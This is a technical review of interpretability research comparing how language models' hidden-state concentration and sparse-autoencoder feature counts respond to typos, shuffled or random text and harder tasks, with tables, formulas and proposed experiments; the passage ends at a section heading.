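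The researchers describe the trends on MMLU-CF as "similar, albeit somewhat dampened", which understates the difference for Llama. Typos in 5 percent of words lowered its score by 15.7 points on MMLU, while typos in 75 percent of words lowered it by only 7.4 points on MMLU-CF. Llama's lower starting score on MMLU-CF doesn't explain this, because it lost about 38 percent of its advantage over random guessing (25 percent accuracy) on MMLU and 26 percent on MMLU-CF. So typos do reduce accuracy on questions the model has not memorised, but a good part of the fall on MMLU may come from changing the wording of memorised questions.

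The results for GPT-4o mini fit this reading. It lost about 7 points when the share of misspelled words rose from 0 to 5 percent, and only about 6 more between 5 and 75 percent. Memory for exact wording could fail at the first typo. A steady rise in the feature count, as in the small GPT-2, would not by itself explain why most of the loss came at the start.

The largest rise in the feature count on MMLU-CF was 10.2 percent, again with typos in 75 percent of words. Part of this rise may be due to prompt length, because Llama, unlike the small model, usually uses more tokens for a misspelled word. If the researchers counted distinct features over the whole prompt, as they did for the small model, the extra tokens alone could raise the count.

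*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides data for estimating the likely size of this effect. In a set of school maths problems, typos in 10 percent of words lengthened the average prompt for a Llama 3.1 8B model from 59 to 62 tokens, or about 5 percent. With typos in 75 percent of words, the increase could be several times larger. Counting features per token would remove the problem. The Llama result therefore shows that the pattern is compatible with a realistic model, but the small GPT-2 result is much stronger evidence that distribution shift itself raises the count.

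### Do newer models still fail on typos?

The models in this test are old by the standards of late 2026. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini date from July 2024 and GPT-5-thinking-nano from August 2025, and all three were small for their time. Newer and larger models still perform worse when the input has typos, but how much worse depends heavily on the test.

Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, on four benchmarks covering reading, everyday physics, sentence completion and school maths. With reasoning off, replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key in 10 percent of words reduced average accuracy from 90.8 to 81.5 percent. With reasoning on, accuracy fell more, from 90.5 to 75.8 percent. The results make it unlikely that reasoning removes the damage from typos. They are only weak evidence that reasoning makes it worse, because the study used just 100 questions per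 benchmark for this model.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from Meta, reports a milder result. Typos alone lowered the MMLU score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by only about 2 percent. Other tests deleted common words, split and merged words, or added spaces. The most harmful of these word-level changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's scores by an average of 6.5 points across six benchmarks, compared with 9.3 for GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting and 9.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. Asking Claude to reason step by step reduced its average loss only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

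A model's general ability is a poor guide to how much accuracy it will lose to typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on working out what a user wants from a short request. The most accurate model on clean text, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, lost nearly nine times as much accuracy from typos as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The test used 500 requests and one random set of typos, so the exact ratio is uncertain. But the same typos can clearly reduce accuracy by very different amounts in models of the same size, and nobody has checked whether the models' feature counts differ correspondingly.

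### Whether the extra features cause the errors

Suresh and colleagues describe the extra features as potentially distracting, but their typo experiments show only that the number of active features rises as accuracy falls. Zhu and colleagues explain the errors differently. In their account, a typo breaks a familiar word into rare fragments, which carry the wrong information and draw a disproportionate share of the attention that later tokens give to the prompt.

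Lengthening prompts with filler such as "um" and "you know" did little harm in their tests. A Llama 3.1 8B model scored 70.9 percent on school maths with filler, compared with 69.8 percent on clean prompts. Key errors reduced its accuracy to 51.8 percent, and swapping neighbouring characters reduced it to 42.0 percent. The researchers found that numeric tokens dominated the failures on these problems, which may be one reason why the losses are so large. Suresh and colleagues, by contrast, left numerals intact because a changed digit can make a question unanswerable.

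To test their explanation, Zhu and colleagues ran the model on 100 misspelled problems and replaced parts of its computation with the corresponding parts from the clean versions. Restoring the vectors of the correct tokens recovered 56 percent of the lost accuracy. Restoring only the clean attention pattern lowered accuracy further, presumably because the model then attended to the right positions but the wrong tokens were still there. Restoring both recovered 71 percent. Two other models also did best with both restored, recovering about half of the lost accuracy. A fourth, Qwen3.5-9B, did not recover, but it had lost so little accuracy that its estimate is very uncertain.

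Broken tokens could well cause both the errors and the extra features, in which case the features themselves might do no harm. But broken tokens cannot explain all of the extra features, because the small GPT-2 takes single characters as input and has no word pieces to break. Filler words would be a useful comparison. If adding them raised the count of distinct features as much as typos do, without lowering accuracy, the count would be a poor measure of harm.

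### Text that loses its structure

*From Noise to Narrative* (Suresh, Joseph and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same five researchers, varied the order of words instead of their spelling. The researchers studied Pythia-160m, a small open language model with 12 layers. They cut ordinary web text into blocks of 30, 10, 6, 2 or 1 words and shuffled the blocks. Smaller blocks preserve less of the grammar and meaning, although every word remains familiar.

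Each layer has its own autoencoder with 24,576 features, trained on normal text. The table gives the average number of active features per token, so the count does not grow with the length of the text.

| Layer | Normal text | 30-word blocks | 6-word blocks | 2-word blocks | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.5 | 29.1 | 29.3 | 29.8 | 30.2 |
| 2 | 16.2 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 16.2 |
| 6 | 32.0 | 33.0 | 33.9 | 38.5 | 43.7 |
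| 9 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 91.5 | 130.4 | 149.0 |
| 11 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 49.6 | 75.5 | 85.7 |
| 12 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 13.5 | 14.9 |

At layer 9, the number of active features rises as the shuffled blocks of text get smaller, and it more than doubles when words are shuffled individually. It barely changes in the first layers. This makes sense if those layers mostly process individual words, which shuffling leaves intact, while later layers combine words and therefore receive combinations that never occur in normal text.

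The last layer offers the closest comparison with the work on last hidden states. Its count of active features rises by only about four, which is a 35 percent increase because the count for normal text is small. With blocks of six words or more, the count falls slightly below that for normal text. The autoencoder for this layer is also weaker than the others. Only 22 percent of its features were ever active in the evaluation, compared with at least 80 percent in every other layer, and the researchers trained it with a smaller penalty on feature strength.

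The paper reports a similar pattern for images, using the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Cutting pictures into small squares and shuffling them raised the number of active features most at layer 6, by 38. The count for an intact picture was 966, so this is an increase of only 4 percent, compared with a doubling for text.

In another experiment, researchers trained autoencoders only on CLIP's internal states for images of random noise. They then showed CLIP ordinary photographs to find which ones activated each feature most. Many features responded to recognisable things, such as dogs, bookshelves or snow. Random noise doesn't depict any of these things, so the structure in these features must come from the model. A few features could also change CLIP's label for an unrelated picture when added to the residual stream. The experiment is some of the best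 support for the idea that models represent familiar concepts even when the input lacks them.

### The link to hallucination

*From Noise to Narrative* also connects features to hallucination, meaning fluent statements that the source does not support. The researchers had Gemma 2B-IT, a small Google model, summarise 1,006 articles. A separate scoring model rated each summary from 0 (fully faithful to the article) to 1 (fully hallucinated). The researchers then fitted a linear model to predict this rating from the features active while Gemma processed the article, before it began writing the summary.

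The features at layer 11 explained about 27 percent of the variation in ratings on articles not used for fitting. They also correctly predicted whether a summary would be more or less hallucinated than the median in 73 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The features at layer 18, the latest layer tested, did not usefully predict the rating.

This prediction depends on which features are active and how strongly, and the number of active features was not an input. The articles were also ordinary and unshuffled. The paper therefore does not show that unfamiliar text leads to hallucination by activating more features. The closest test of the count comes from the image experiments, where the number of active features at layer 6 modestly predicted whether CLIP would mislabel a picture. Given one mislabelled and one correctly labelled picture, ranking them by this number would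 give the right order about 65 percent of the time.

An intervention gives some evidence that these features contribute to hallucination. Suresh and colleagues switched off the ten layer-11 features that mattered most to the prediction and had Gemma summarise the articles again. Among the 252 articles with the most hallucinated summaries, the average hallucination rating fell from 0.91 to 0.72. Because these summaries were selected as the worst, almost any change to the model might improve their average somewhat. Switching off ten randomly chosen features would show how much of the improvement is due to the selection.

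### Random tokens and the "feature explosion"

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) includes the most extreme inputs, sequences of random tokens. The paper's main aim is a mathematical bound on a model's error on new data, based on how many dictionary features the model uses. It also reports counts of active features on English web text, Python code and random tokens, with 2.24 million tokens of each. The counts come from layer 6 of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and layer 12 of Gemma-2B.

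| Input | GPT-2 Small, mean | GPT-2 Small, maximum | Gemma-2B, mean | Gemma-2B, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.0 | 165 | 60.3 | 237 |
| Python code | 60.0 | 203 | 64.3 | 382 |
| Random tokens | 78.9 | 419 | 78.3 | 3,840 |

Random tokens raise the mean number of active features by 52 percent in GPT-2 Small and 30 percent in Gemma-2B. Code raises it by less in both models, as one would expect if code is more familiar than random tokens.

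Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count the encoder's non-zero outputs before the autoencoder keeps the 64 strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so the counts can exceed 64 and vary with the input. They apply this cut only when they reconstruct the hidden state to calculate their bound. The means also show that the encoder alone sets almost all of its 24,576 or 16,384 values to zero.

The word "explosion" describes the extreme counts better than the typical ones. The two researchers suggest raising an alarm when more than 500 features are active. GPT-2 Small would never trigger it, even on random tokens. In Gemma-2B, the counts on random tokens have a mean of 78 and a standard deviation of 94, so fewer than 5 percent of them can exceed 500. The large standard deviation also means that a few very high counts contribute to Gemma's higher mean.

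The result also depends on whether one counts features per token or over a whole dataset. Random tokens activated more of Gemma's features at once than English did, but after the cut to 64 features per token, they used slightly fewer features overall (15,114 compared with 15,985).

### Why a surprising input should need more features

Suresh and colleagues explain the higher counts with an idea from information theory. An efficient code uses fewer bits for common messages than for rare ones. A message with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so one that occurs half the time takes 1 bit and one that occurs once in every 1,024 messages takes 10.

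A sparse autoencoder resembles such a code because training gives it directions that describe common hidden states with few features. An unusual state has no direction that fits it well, so describing it takes more features, often rarely used ones, and still leaves a larger error. Encoding the extra features and the error takes more bits. By this argument, a state that needs many bits is unlikely under the training distribution.

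The example vectors from the first section show this on a small scale. The peaked vector (9, 3, 3, 1) took four features to represent until a matching direction was added to the dictionary. Training would probably add such a direction if vectors like this were common.

A short calculation turns the idea into a formula. Suppose feature $i$ is active on a fraction $p_i$ of the training examples, independently of the others. Listing which features are on and which are off then costs

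$$-\sum_{\text{on}} \log p_i \;-\; \sum_{\text{off}} \log(1-p_i) \;=\; C + \sum_{\text{on}} \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i},$$

where $C$ is the cost when every feature is off and is the same for all inputs. Each active feature adds $\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$. With natural logarithms, a feature active on 1 percent of training examples adds about 4.6, and one active on 0.1 percent adds about 6.9. A feature active on more than half of the examples has a negative cost, because its absence would be the surprise.

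The independence assumption is also the weak point, because the code gives a combination of common features a short description even if that combination never occurred in training. The question about the birth year of Barack's wife, for example, is new only because it joins two familiar facts. The argument predicts more active features only if joining them puts the hidden state somewhere that the dictionary describes badly. It therefore applies better to typos, shuffled words and random tokens, which are the inputs researchers have mostly tested, than to new combinations of known parts.

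### The energy score

Suresh and colleagues combine the two costs into one number, which they call the energy score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - Dz\|_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

As before, $x$ is a hidden state, $z$ holds the feature strengths and $Dz$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction. The first term is the squared reconstruction error divided by $s$, the median error on the autoencoder's training data, so it equals 1 for a state with a typical error. The second term adds up the active features and gives rare ones more weight, using the same expression as the calculation above.

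The score multiplies each weight by the feature's strength $z_i$, whereas a true description length counts only whether the feature is on. A feature active on 1 percent of training examples adds 4.6 to the score at strength 1 and 9.2 at strength 2. A hidden state with a larger norm can therefore score higher even if it activates the same features.

The researchers computed the average score of several kinds of text, using layer 6 of the small GPT-2 and layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B.

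| Model | Text | Mean energy score |
|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 | TinyStories, clean | 527.9 |
| Small GPT-2 | TinyStories, typos in 50% of words | 568.7 |
| Small GPT-2 | Modern poetry | 558.0 |
| Small GPT-2 | Shakespeare | 600.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TinyStories, clean | 771.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TinyStories, typos in 80% of words | 858.9 |

Typos in half of the words raise the score by 40.8, or about 8 percent. Suresh and colleagues say that their scaling makes the two terms comparable, but the means suggest that the score is mostly the second term, a weighted sum of feature strengths. If the first term, reconstruction error, is close to 1 for a typical clean state, the second supplies nearly all of the mean clean score of 527.9. Reconstruction error would then have to grow to about 40 times its usual size to produce the rise alone.

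The result does not depend on one particular autoencoder. Three more autoencoders, trained from different random starting points, gave nearly identical score distributions, even though such autoencoders learn different individual features. The result is also not limited to spelling. Shakespeare scores higher than stories with half of their words misspelled, and modern poetry, whose language is closer to that of the stories, scores lower than both.

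The scores of clean and misspelled stories overlap more in Llama than in the small GPT-2. Suresh and colleagues attribute this to Llama's much larger and more varied training text, which probably contained many typos. One would expect this if the score reflects familiarity, but the two models also differ in size, tokens and autoencoder.

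## The view that last-layer sparsity reflects the word about to be predicted

The last hidden state has one immediate use, scoring the next token. Two prompts that lead to different predictions must therefore have different last hidden states, however familiar the prompts are. So the rival explanation for the models trained from scratch may also apply to Jin and colleagues' other results. Harder inputs may give more concentrated states because the model makes a different prediction on them, often a less certain one.

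The case for this reading combines two sets of published findings. In some models, a few last-layer coordinates push predictions towards common words, and networks tend to give a default answer when their uncertainty is high. Nobody seems to have linked these findings to coordinate concentration or tested the link. Jin and colleagues come closest, writing that long contexts mainly change the "final-stage computation" that prepares the prediction.

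### A few coordinates that favour common words

In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words and recorded the last-layer vector it used to predict the next token. They ranked the absolute values of all coordinates on all passages and counted the top 1 percent as extreme. They called a coordinate an outlier dimension if its median value was extreme, which means it was extreme on at least half of the passages.

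Each model has between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions, out of a total of 3,584 to 5,120. To see what the outliers do, the researchers set them to zero in one test and set all the other dimensions to zero in another.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, outliers removed | Accuracy, only outliers kept | Different tokens predicted, full model | Different tokens predicted, outliers removed |
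|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
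| Stable 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Removing its outliers, which are less than 1 percent of its coordinates, cut Qwen 14B's accuracy by more than a third. Removing equally many random coordinates never changed any model's accuracy by more than 0.1 percent. Most models predicted a wider range of words without their outliers, and most predicted a few very common words when only the outliers were kept. OLMo2 13B, for example, then predicted "the" for 21,532 of the 50,000 passages. This is crude but still gets some predictions right, since "the" and "a" are the right answer 7.5 percent of the time.

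The outlier dimensions favor common words by nearly the same amount in every context. When Pythia 12B predicts "States", they still add about 5 to the score of "the", roughly as much as when it predicts "the". The model predicts "States" because the other 5,084 coordinates add even more to the score of "States". Macocco and colleagues therefore compare the outliers to a constant term that the remaining coordinates must outweigh whenever a rarer word fits better.

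Three models don't fit this account. OPT 13B and Gemma 9B barely depend on their outliers, whose contributions to the scores add up to almost nothing. Stable 12B does depend on its outliers, but it predicts far fewer different words without them, and they don't favour any common word when all other dimensions are removed. Outliers also aren't the only way to favour common words. After 500 training steps, Pythia 12B had a single outlier dimension but already predicted "the", "that" and "and" too often. A sizeable group of outliers formed only around steps 3,000 to 4,000.

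Even 38 outliers can matter to Top-k Energy, because it squares every value. In Qwen 14B, the outliers' absolute values are on average 8.8 standard deviations above the mean absolute value. If the coordinates followed a normal distribution, that mean would be about 1.3 standard deviations of the absolute values, so a typical outlier would be about 10 standard deviations in size. Its square would be 37 times the average square, and the 38 outliers together would account for about 28 percent of the sum of squares. Real coordinates are more uneven than a normal distribution, so the true share is larger.

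### Falling back on a constant guess

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) studied what networks predict as inputs move away from their training data. They compared these predictions with the best constant guess, the single answer that would give the lowest average training loss if the network ignored its input. For an ordinary classifier, this is the mix of labels in the training data. If 70 percent of the training photos show cats, this guess gives "cat" a probability of 70 percent.

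The researchers trained networks on eight datasets, most of which contained images. They measured distribution shift by how well a small separate model could tell the test data from the training data. The better this model could do so, the closer the network's predictions came to the constant guess. The pattern appeared for several kinds of shift, including noisy photographs and drawings of familiar objects. Adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead a network, were one exception.

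Kang and colleagues attribute the pattern to a loss of signal. Training inputs produce internal vectors that line up with the directions the next layer's weights respond to. Unfamiliar inputs line up less well, so their vectors shrink from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, the biases alone produced nearly the best single guess for all inputs.

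The best constant guess for a language model is a table of word frequencies. Suppose token $t$ makes up a share $f_t$ of the training text, and a model always gives it the probability $q_t$. Its average loss is

$$-\sum_t f_t \ln q_t,$$

which is lowest when $q_t = f_t$ for every token. A pretrained model that reverted fully would therefore put common words such as "the" at the top of every prediction.

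The claim that large language models revert in this way extrapolates from these experiments, in which the only text model was DistilBERT, a small network that the researchers trained to classify reviews. The proposed mechanism also needs changes to fit large language models, because they rescale the last hidden state before scoring tokens, which undoes a simple loss of length. In addition, the final normalisation in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 14B has no bias. Outlier dimensions could supply the constant that a bias would provide, but nobody has shown that they do.

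In a later study, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 7B's default predictions depended on the answers used in fine-tuning, not on which words are common. They fine-tuned the model on multiple-choice questions and controlled the answers to the unfamiliar ones. When these answers were an even mix of A, B, C and D, the model's predictions moved towards 25 percent for each letter as test questions became less familiar. When they were half B and half C, the predictions moved towards an even split between B and C.

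The same happened with trivia. A model that learned to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave this answer more often the less familiar a new question was. Another model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but attached to random questions, and its use of the phrase did not depend on familiarity. Rewards can also set the default. When a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 3, random guessing among four options earns −1.75 points on average. The model guessed when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when there was no penalty for it.

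These experiments support the idea of a default, but they weaken the link to common words because Jin and colleagues gave their models chat prompts and often asked for a single letter. They also don't isolate unfamiliarity, because Kang and colleagues call a question unfamiliar when the pretrained model does badly on it, which this report calls difficulty.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

The last layer also contains neurons that make predictions more or less certain. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how two kinds work.

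Entropy neurons are named after the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which rises as the prediction becomes less certain. These neurons add a large vector in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero, so it barely changes any score directly. But it makes the state longer, and the final normalisation then shrinks everything else in the state. If this halves the scores 2, 1 and −2 from the first section, the probabilities go from 72, 27 and 1 percent to 57, 35 and 8 percent, which keeps the ranking but makes the prediction less certain. In GPT-2 Small, capping one such neuron while the model processed repeated text reduced the entropy by up to 70 percent.

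The added vector could change coordinate concentration without changing the predicted word. Top-k Energy would rise if the vector lay along a few coordinates and could fall if it were spread over many. Stolfo and colleagues did not measure how widely the vector is spread.

Token frequency neurons move a model's prediction towards or away from the frequencies of tokens in its training text. Researchers studied these neurons in Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, and found that the model's less confident predictions were closer to those frequencies. This is the most direct evidence that a language model relies more on token frequencies when it is less confident.

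However, the neuron they examined most closely lowers confidence by suppressing common words and promoting rare ones. The model apparently predicts common words more often than they occur, so predicting them less brings it closer to the true frequencies. An unsure model can therefore approach the constant guess without raising the probability it gives to "the".

Entropy neurons also affect how models respond to prompts that contradict facts the models learned in training. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) used prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and fixed the entropy neurons at their average activity. In the small model Phi-1.5, among answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the learned fact, 2.5 percent switched to the prompt's false claim, compared with 0.3 percent when random neurons were fixed instead. Among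 answers that had matched the learned fact, 0.4 percent switched, compared with 0.2 percent for random neurons. The effects are small, but they show that confidence-regulating neurons influence the answer when a prompt contradicts what the model has learned, which is one of the conditions that Jin and colleagues tested.

### How the steps would fit together

On a hard input, the context gives the model little reason to prefer one particular token. The coordinates that normally outweigh the push towards common words stay small, while the outlier dimensions keep their size. If the outliers hold a squared size of $A$ and all other coordinates hold $B$, the outliers' share is

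$$\frac{A}{A+B}.$$

With $A = 30$ and $B = 70$, the outliers' share, $A/(A+B)$, is 30 percent. If $B$ falls to 40, the share rises to 43 percent, although the outliers have not changed. Top-k Energy also rises, because the outliers are nearly always among the largest 5 percent of coordinates.

Two steps of this argument are published findings. The outliers push steadily in five of eight models, and in Pythia 410M, unsure predictions drift towards token frequencies. The rest is inference, since nobody has shown that the other coordinates shrink when a model is unsure, that this happens on the hard inputs of Jin and colleagues, or that it is large enough to explain their results. The outliers are also not perfectly constant. In Pythia 12B, many of them vary with how common the predicted word is, some rising and others falling.

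The location of the effect fits the argument. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Jin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between the difficulty of maths problems and Top-5% Energy at the last layer, but −0.07 at layer 8. Macocco and colleagues found that most last-layer outliers are not outliers in earlier layers. An effect that depends on these outliers should therefore appear late, but so should an effect that depends on anything else the model computes just before its prediction.

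The similarity between hidden states also provides some support. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, found that hidden vectors point in more similar directions where a model predicts text less well. A growing outlier share would produce this similarity as well as making states more concentrated. If two states have the same outlier part and their other coordinates are unrelated, the cosine of the angle between them is again $A/(A+B)$.

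The small models that Jin and colleagues trained from scratch are harder to explain this way. Their Top-5% Energy stayed within about 4 percentage points of the 28 percent expected from random draws, so strong outliers can contribute little to it. Something else must explain why the models' states were slightly sparser on the hard test set. The ambiguity of that set could still be the cause, but it would have to act through other coordinates.

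### What else changes when a task gets harder

In one test, Jin and colleagues gave models accurate passages and altered versions that conflict with what the models have learned, and the altered passages produced more concentrated states. This result has an obvious alternative explanation, because the model must judge whether a statement is correct and answer "True" or "False". A model that does this well will write "True" after the accurate passages and "False" after the altered ones. The higher concentration on conflicting passages could therefore be a difference between the states that precede the two answers. Comparing accurate and altered passages that led to the same answer would show how much of the effect remains.

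Adding wrong options to a multiple-choice question also made the states sparser, but it lengthens the prompt and creates new possible answers. If a model guesses evenly among the options, going from 10 to 20 raises the entropy of its prediction from 3.3 to 4.3 bits. This method of making the question harder therefore also makes the next token more uncertain.

Longer contexts gave sparser states too. They keep the question and the answer format fixed, but they lengthen the prompt from about 8,000 tokens to as many as 64,000. Length itself might affect the last layer, for example by changing how attention is distributed, and the result could then have nothing to do with difficulty. A useful control would be to add padding that doesn't change accuracy.

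The next token may also differ between easy and hard maths problems, though less obviously. The prompt asks for the final answer "in the end", so the next token is usually the first word of a written solution rather than the answer. An easy problem may call for a direct statement, while a hard one may call for a stock opening such as "To solve this". A model can predict that opening with near certainty even when it can't predict the answer. If this happens on hard problems, uncertainty about the next token can't explain why they give sparser states, but the identity of the token still could.

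Jin and colleagues also placed different contexts before a simple question, such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", and measured the last hidden state of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Context before the question | Example | Top-5% Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Related sentence | On the inside, bananas are white. | 0.57 |
| Irrelevant sentence | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | 0.58 |
| False sentence | On the inside, bananas are green. | 0.60 |
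| Random word | Promotion | 0.76 |

They interpret this as a steady increase with distribution shift. But the three sentences differ by less than 3 points, and the 16-point jump comes when a single word replaces the full sentence. The jump could therefore be due to the word's randomness or to the lack of a sentence. Testing a relevant single word, such as "Fruit", and testing the question with no context would both help to tell which.

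The same test hints at which coordinates change. The sum of absolute values fell by 27 percent from the related sentence to the random word. Roughly estimated, it would fall by about that much if the largest 5 percent of coordinates kept their size and all the others shrank. If the vector had kept its length instead, the sum would have fallen by less than 20 percent. The outlier account predicts that large coordinates keep their size, but this pattern also fits the familiarity account of Jin and colleagues.

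### Why the agreement between tests matters

The best reply to these rival explanations is that very different manipulations have the same effect. Extra options leave the question unchanged. A knowledge conflict may change a single word and hardly affects the length. Long contexts make the prompt much longer and the random word makes it shorter, yet both give sparser states. Difficulty would explain all these results, so a separate explanation for each looks contrived. Jin and colleagues make this argument, and they found the pattern in several sizes of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models.

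The reply largely rules out prompt length as the common cause. It is much weaker evidence against the prediction account, because almost anything that makes a task harder also changes the next-token probabilities. On a multiple-choice test, difficulty and uncertainty about the next token are nearly the same, since a model that can't work out the answer spreads probability across several answer letters. The agreement between the tests suggests a shared cause, but it doesn't show whether that cause is difficulty or the prediction.

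The choice of models also leaves the question open, because Macocco and colleagues found outliers that favour common words in both the Qwen and Llama families. Gemma 9B and OPT 13B would be a better test, since their outliers have almost no effect on the scores. If harder inputs gave equally sparse states in those models, a push towards common words could not be the general explanation.

### Experiments that would decide

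The simplest experiment is to remove the outlier dimensions and measure concentration again. Researchers would identify the outliers on ordinary text, so that the choice doesn't depend on the easy and hard inputs, and then compute Top-k Energy from the remaining coordinates. This requires only the hidden states and no new training. If the difference between easy and hard inputs disappeared, the outliers would be responsible for it. If the difference remained, the outlier account would be wrong, although the prediction could still affect concentration another way.

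A broader experiment would compare easy and hard inputs with the same prompt length, the same output entropy and the same most likely next token. Concentration should still differ between them if the familiarity account is right, but not if the prediction account is. However, if difficulty concentrates the state by raising the output entropy, holding entropy fixed also removes this real effect of difficulty. Finding no difference would therefore show only that concentration carries no information about difficulty beyond what is in the output probabilities, not that difficulty is irrelevant.

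Researchers could also tell a model to begin its solution to the same maths problem with a particular word, which would change the next token but not the difficulty. If Top-k Energy then shifted by as much as it does between easy and hard problems, that would be strong evidence for the prediction account.

The two accounts differ most clearly in their predictions for familiar inputs with an uncertain next word and unfamiliar inputs with a predictable one. "My favourite colour is" is an ordinary phrase with many possible continuations. A long string of random tokens that appears twice in a row is unlike normal text, yet a model that copies well can predict the second half with high confidence. The repeated string should give the sparser state if sparsity depends on familiarity, whereas the colour phrase should if it depends on uncertainty.

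## Whether the two findings conflict

The two measurements are of different quantities, so they do not conflict. Jin and colleagues measured how unevenly a hidden state's squared size is distributed over its coordinates. Suresh and colleagues counted the dictionary features that an autoencoder uses to rebuild hidden states. When one number rises, the other can rise, fall or stay the same. The explanations are harder to reconcile, since one group describes a model that draws on too few features and the other describes a model that draws on too many.

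### One vector, two kinds of sparsity

Take a hidden state with two coordinates and a dictionary with two features, (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707). The vector (0.707, 0.707) has two equal coordinates, but a single feature rebuilds it exactly. The vector (1, 0) has all its size in one coordinate, but rebuilding it takes both features:

$$0.707\,(0.707,\ 0.707) + 0.707\,(0.707,\ -0.707) \approx (1,\ 0).$$

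The table shows what happens as the vector turns gradually from (0.707, 0.707) to (1, 0).

| Vector | Squared size in the larger coordinate | Strength of feature (0.707, 0.707) | Strength of feature (0.707, −0.707) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0.87, 0.50) | 75% | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| (0.97, 0.26) | 93% | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0) | 100% | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The coordinates become sparser at every step while the weaker feature gains strength. With a dictionary of (1, 0) and (0, 1), sparser coordinates would instead go with sparser features. So the relation between the two measures depends on how the dictionary's directions are oriented relative to the coordinate axes.

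In a real model, outlier dimensions could make both numbers rise together. Suppose an ordinary input activates five features of strength 4 and an unfamiliar one activates twenty of strength 1, all roughly at right angles. The five strong features have a combined squared size of 5 × 16 = 80, and the twenty weak ones have 20 × 1 = 20. If the outlier dimensions add 30 in both cases, their share of the total rises from 27 to 60 percent while the number of active features quadruples. This example is hypothetical, and no published measurement shows that the effect occurs.

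The explanations do conflict. Discussing their test with a random word before a question, Jin and colleagues write that "nonsensical inputs fail to activate broad semantic circuits". But random tokens activated more features per token in both models that Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal studied. Because a coordinate is not the same thing as a circuit, concentration on a few coordinates does not show that a model is using fewer concepts.

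Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal overreach in the other direction. They justify using an autoencoder by arguing that a model's own units are a poor basis for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because the units "often remain densely active even under distribution shifts". The results for last hidden states suggest that this is not true of every layer.

### How a rotation removes the sparsity

Coordinate concentration also depends on the choice of axes. In an earlier example, rotating a last hidden state together with the token rows made the state more concentrated without changing any score. A rotation can also remove concentration. Rotating (2, 0, 0, 0) into (1, 1, 1, 1) takes the state from as sparse as possible to as dense as possible, lowering Top-25% Energy from 1 to 0.25 and raising effective rank from 0.25 to 1.

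An engineer can do the same to the whole residual stream. Each block reads the stream through one set of matrices and writes to it through another, so the engineer can rotate the stream and adjust the matrices to match. The normalisation steps in Llama and Qwen models divide a vector by a measure of its length, which rotation doesn't change. They also multiply each coordinate by a learned number, but before rotating the stream, the engineer can merge these numbers into the matrices that follow.

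Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used rotation to speed up language models. Their method, LaRoSA, rotates the activations in each layer into a form that is easier to make sparse, then keeps only the largest values. It needs no further training, which shows how much measured sparsity can depend on the axes.

Rotating the hidden states does not change feature counts if the dictionary rotates with them. An autoencoder's training loss depends only on the reconstruction error and the feature strengths, and this rotation changes neither. The count does depend on the dictionary, including its size, sparsity penalty and training text.

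Jin and colleagues measured the states for easy and hard inputs on the same axes, so the difference between them is real. The rotation example shows only that being concentrated on those axes doesn't imply using less of the model.

### When single coordinates are meaningful

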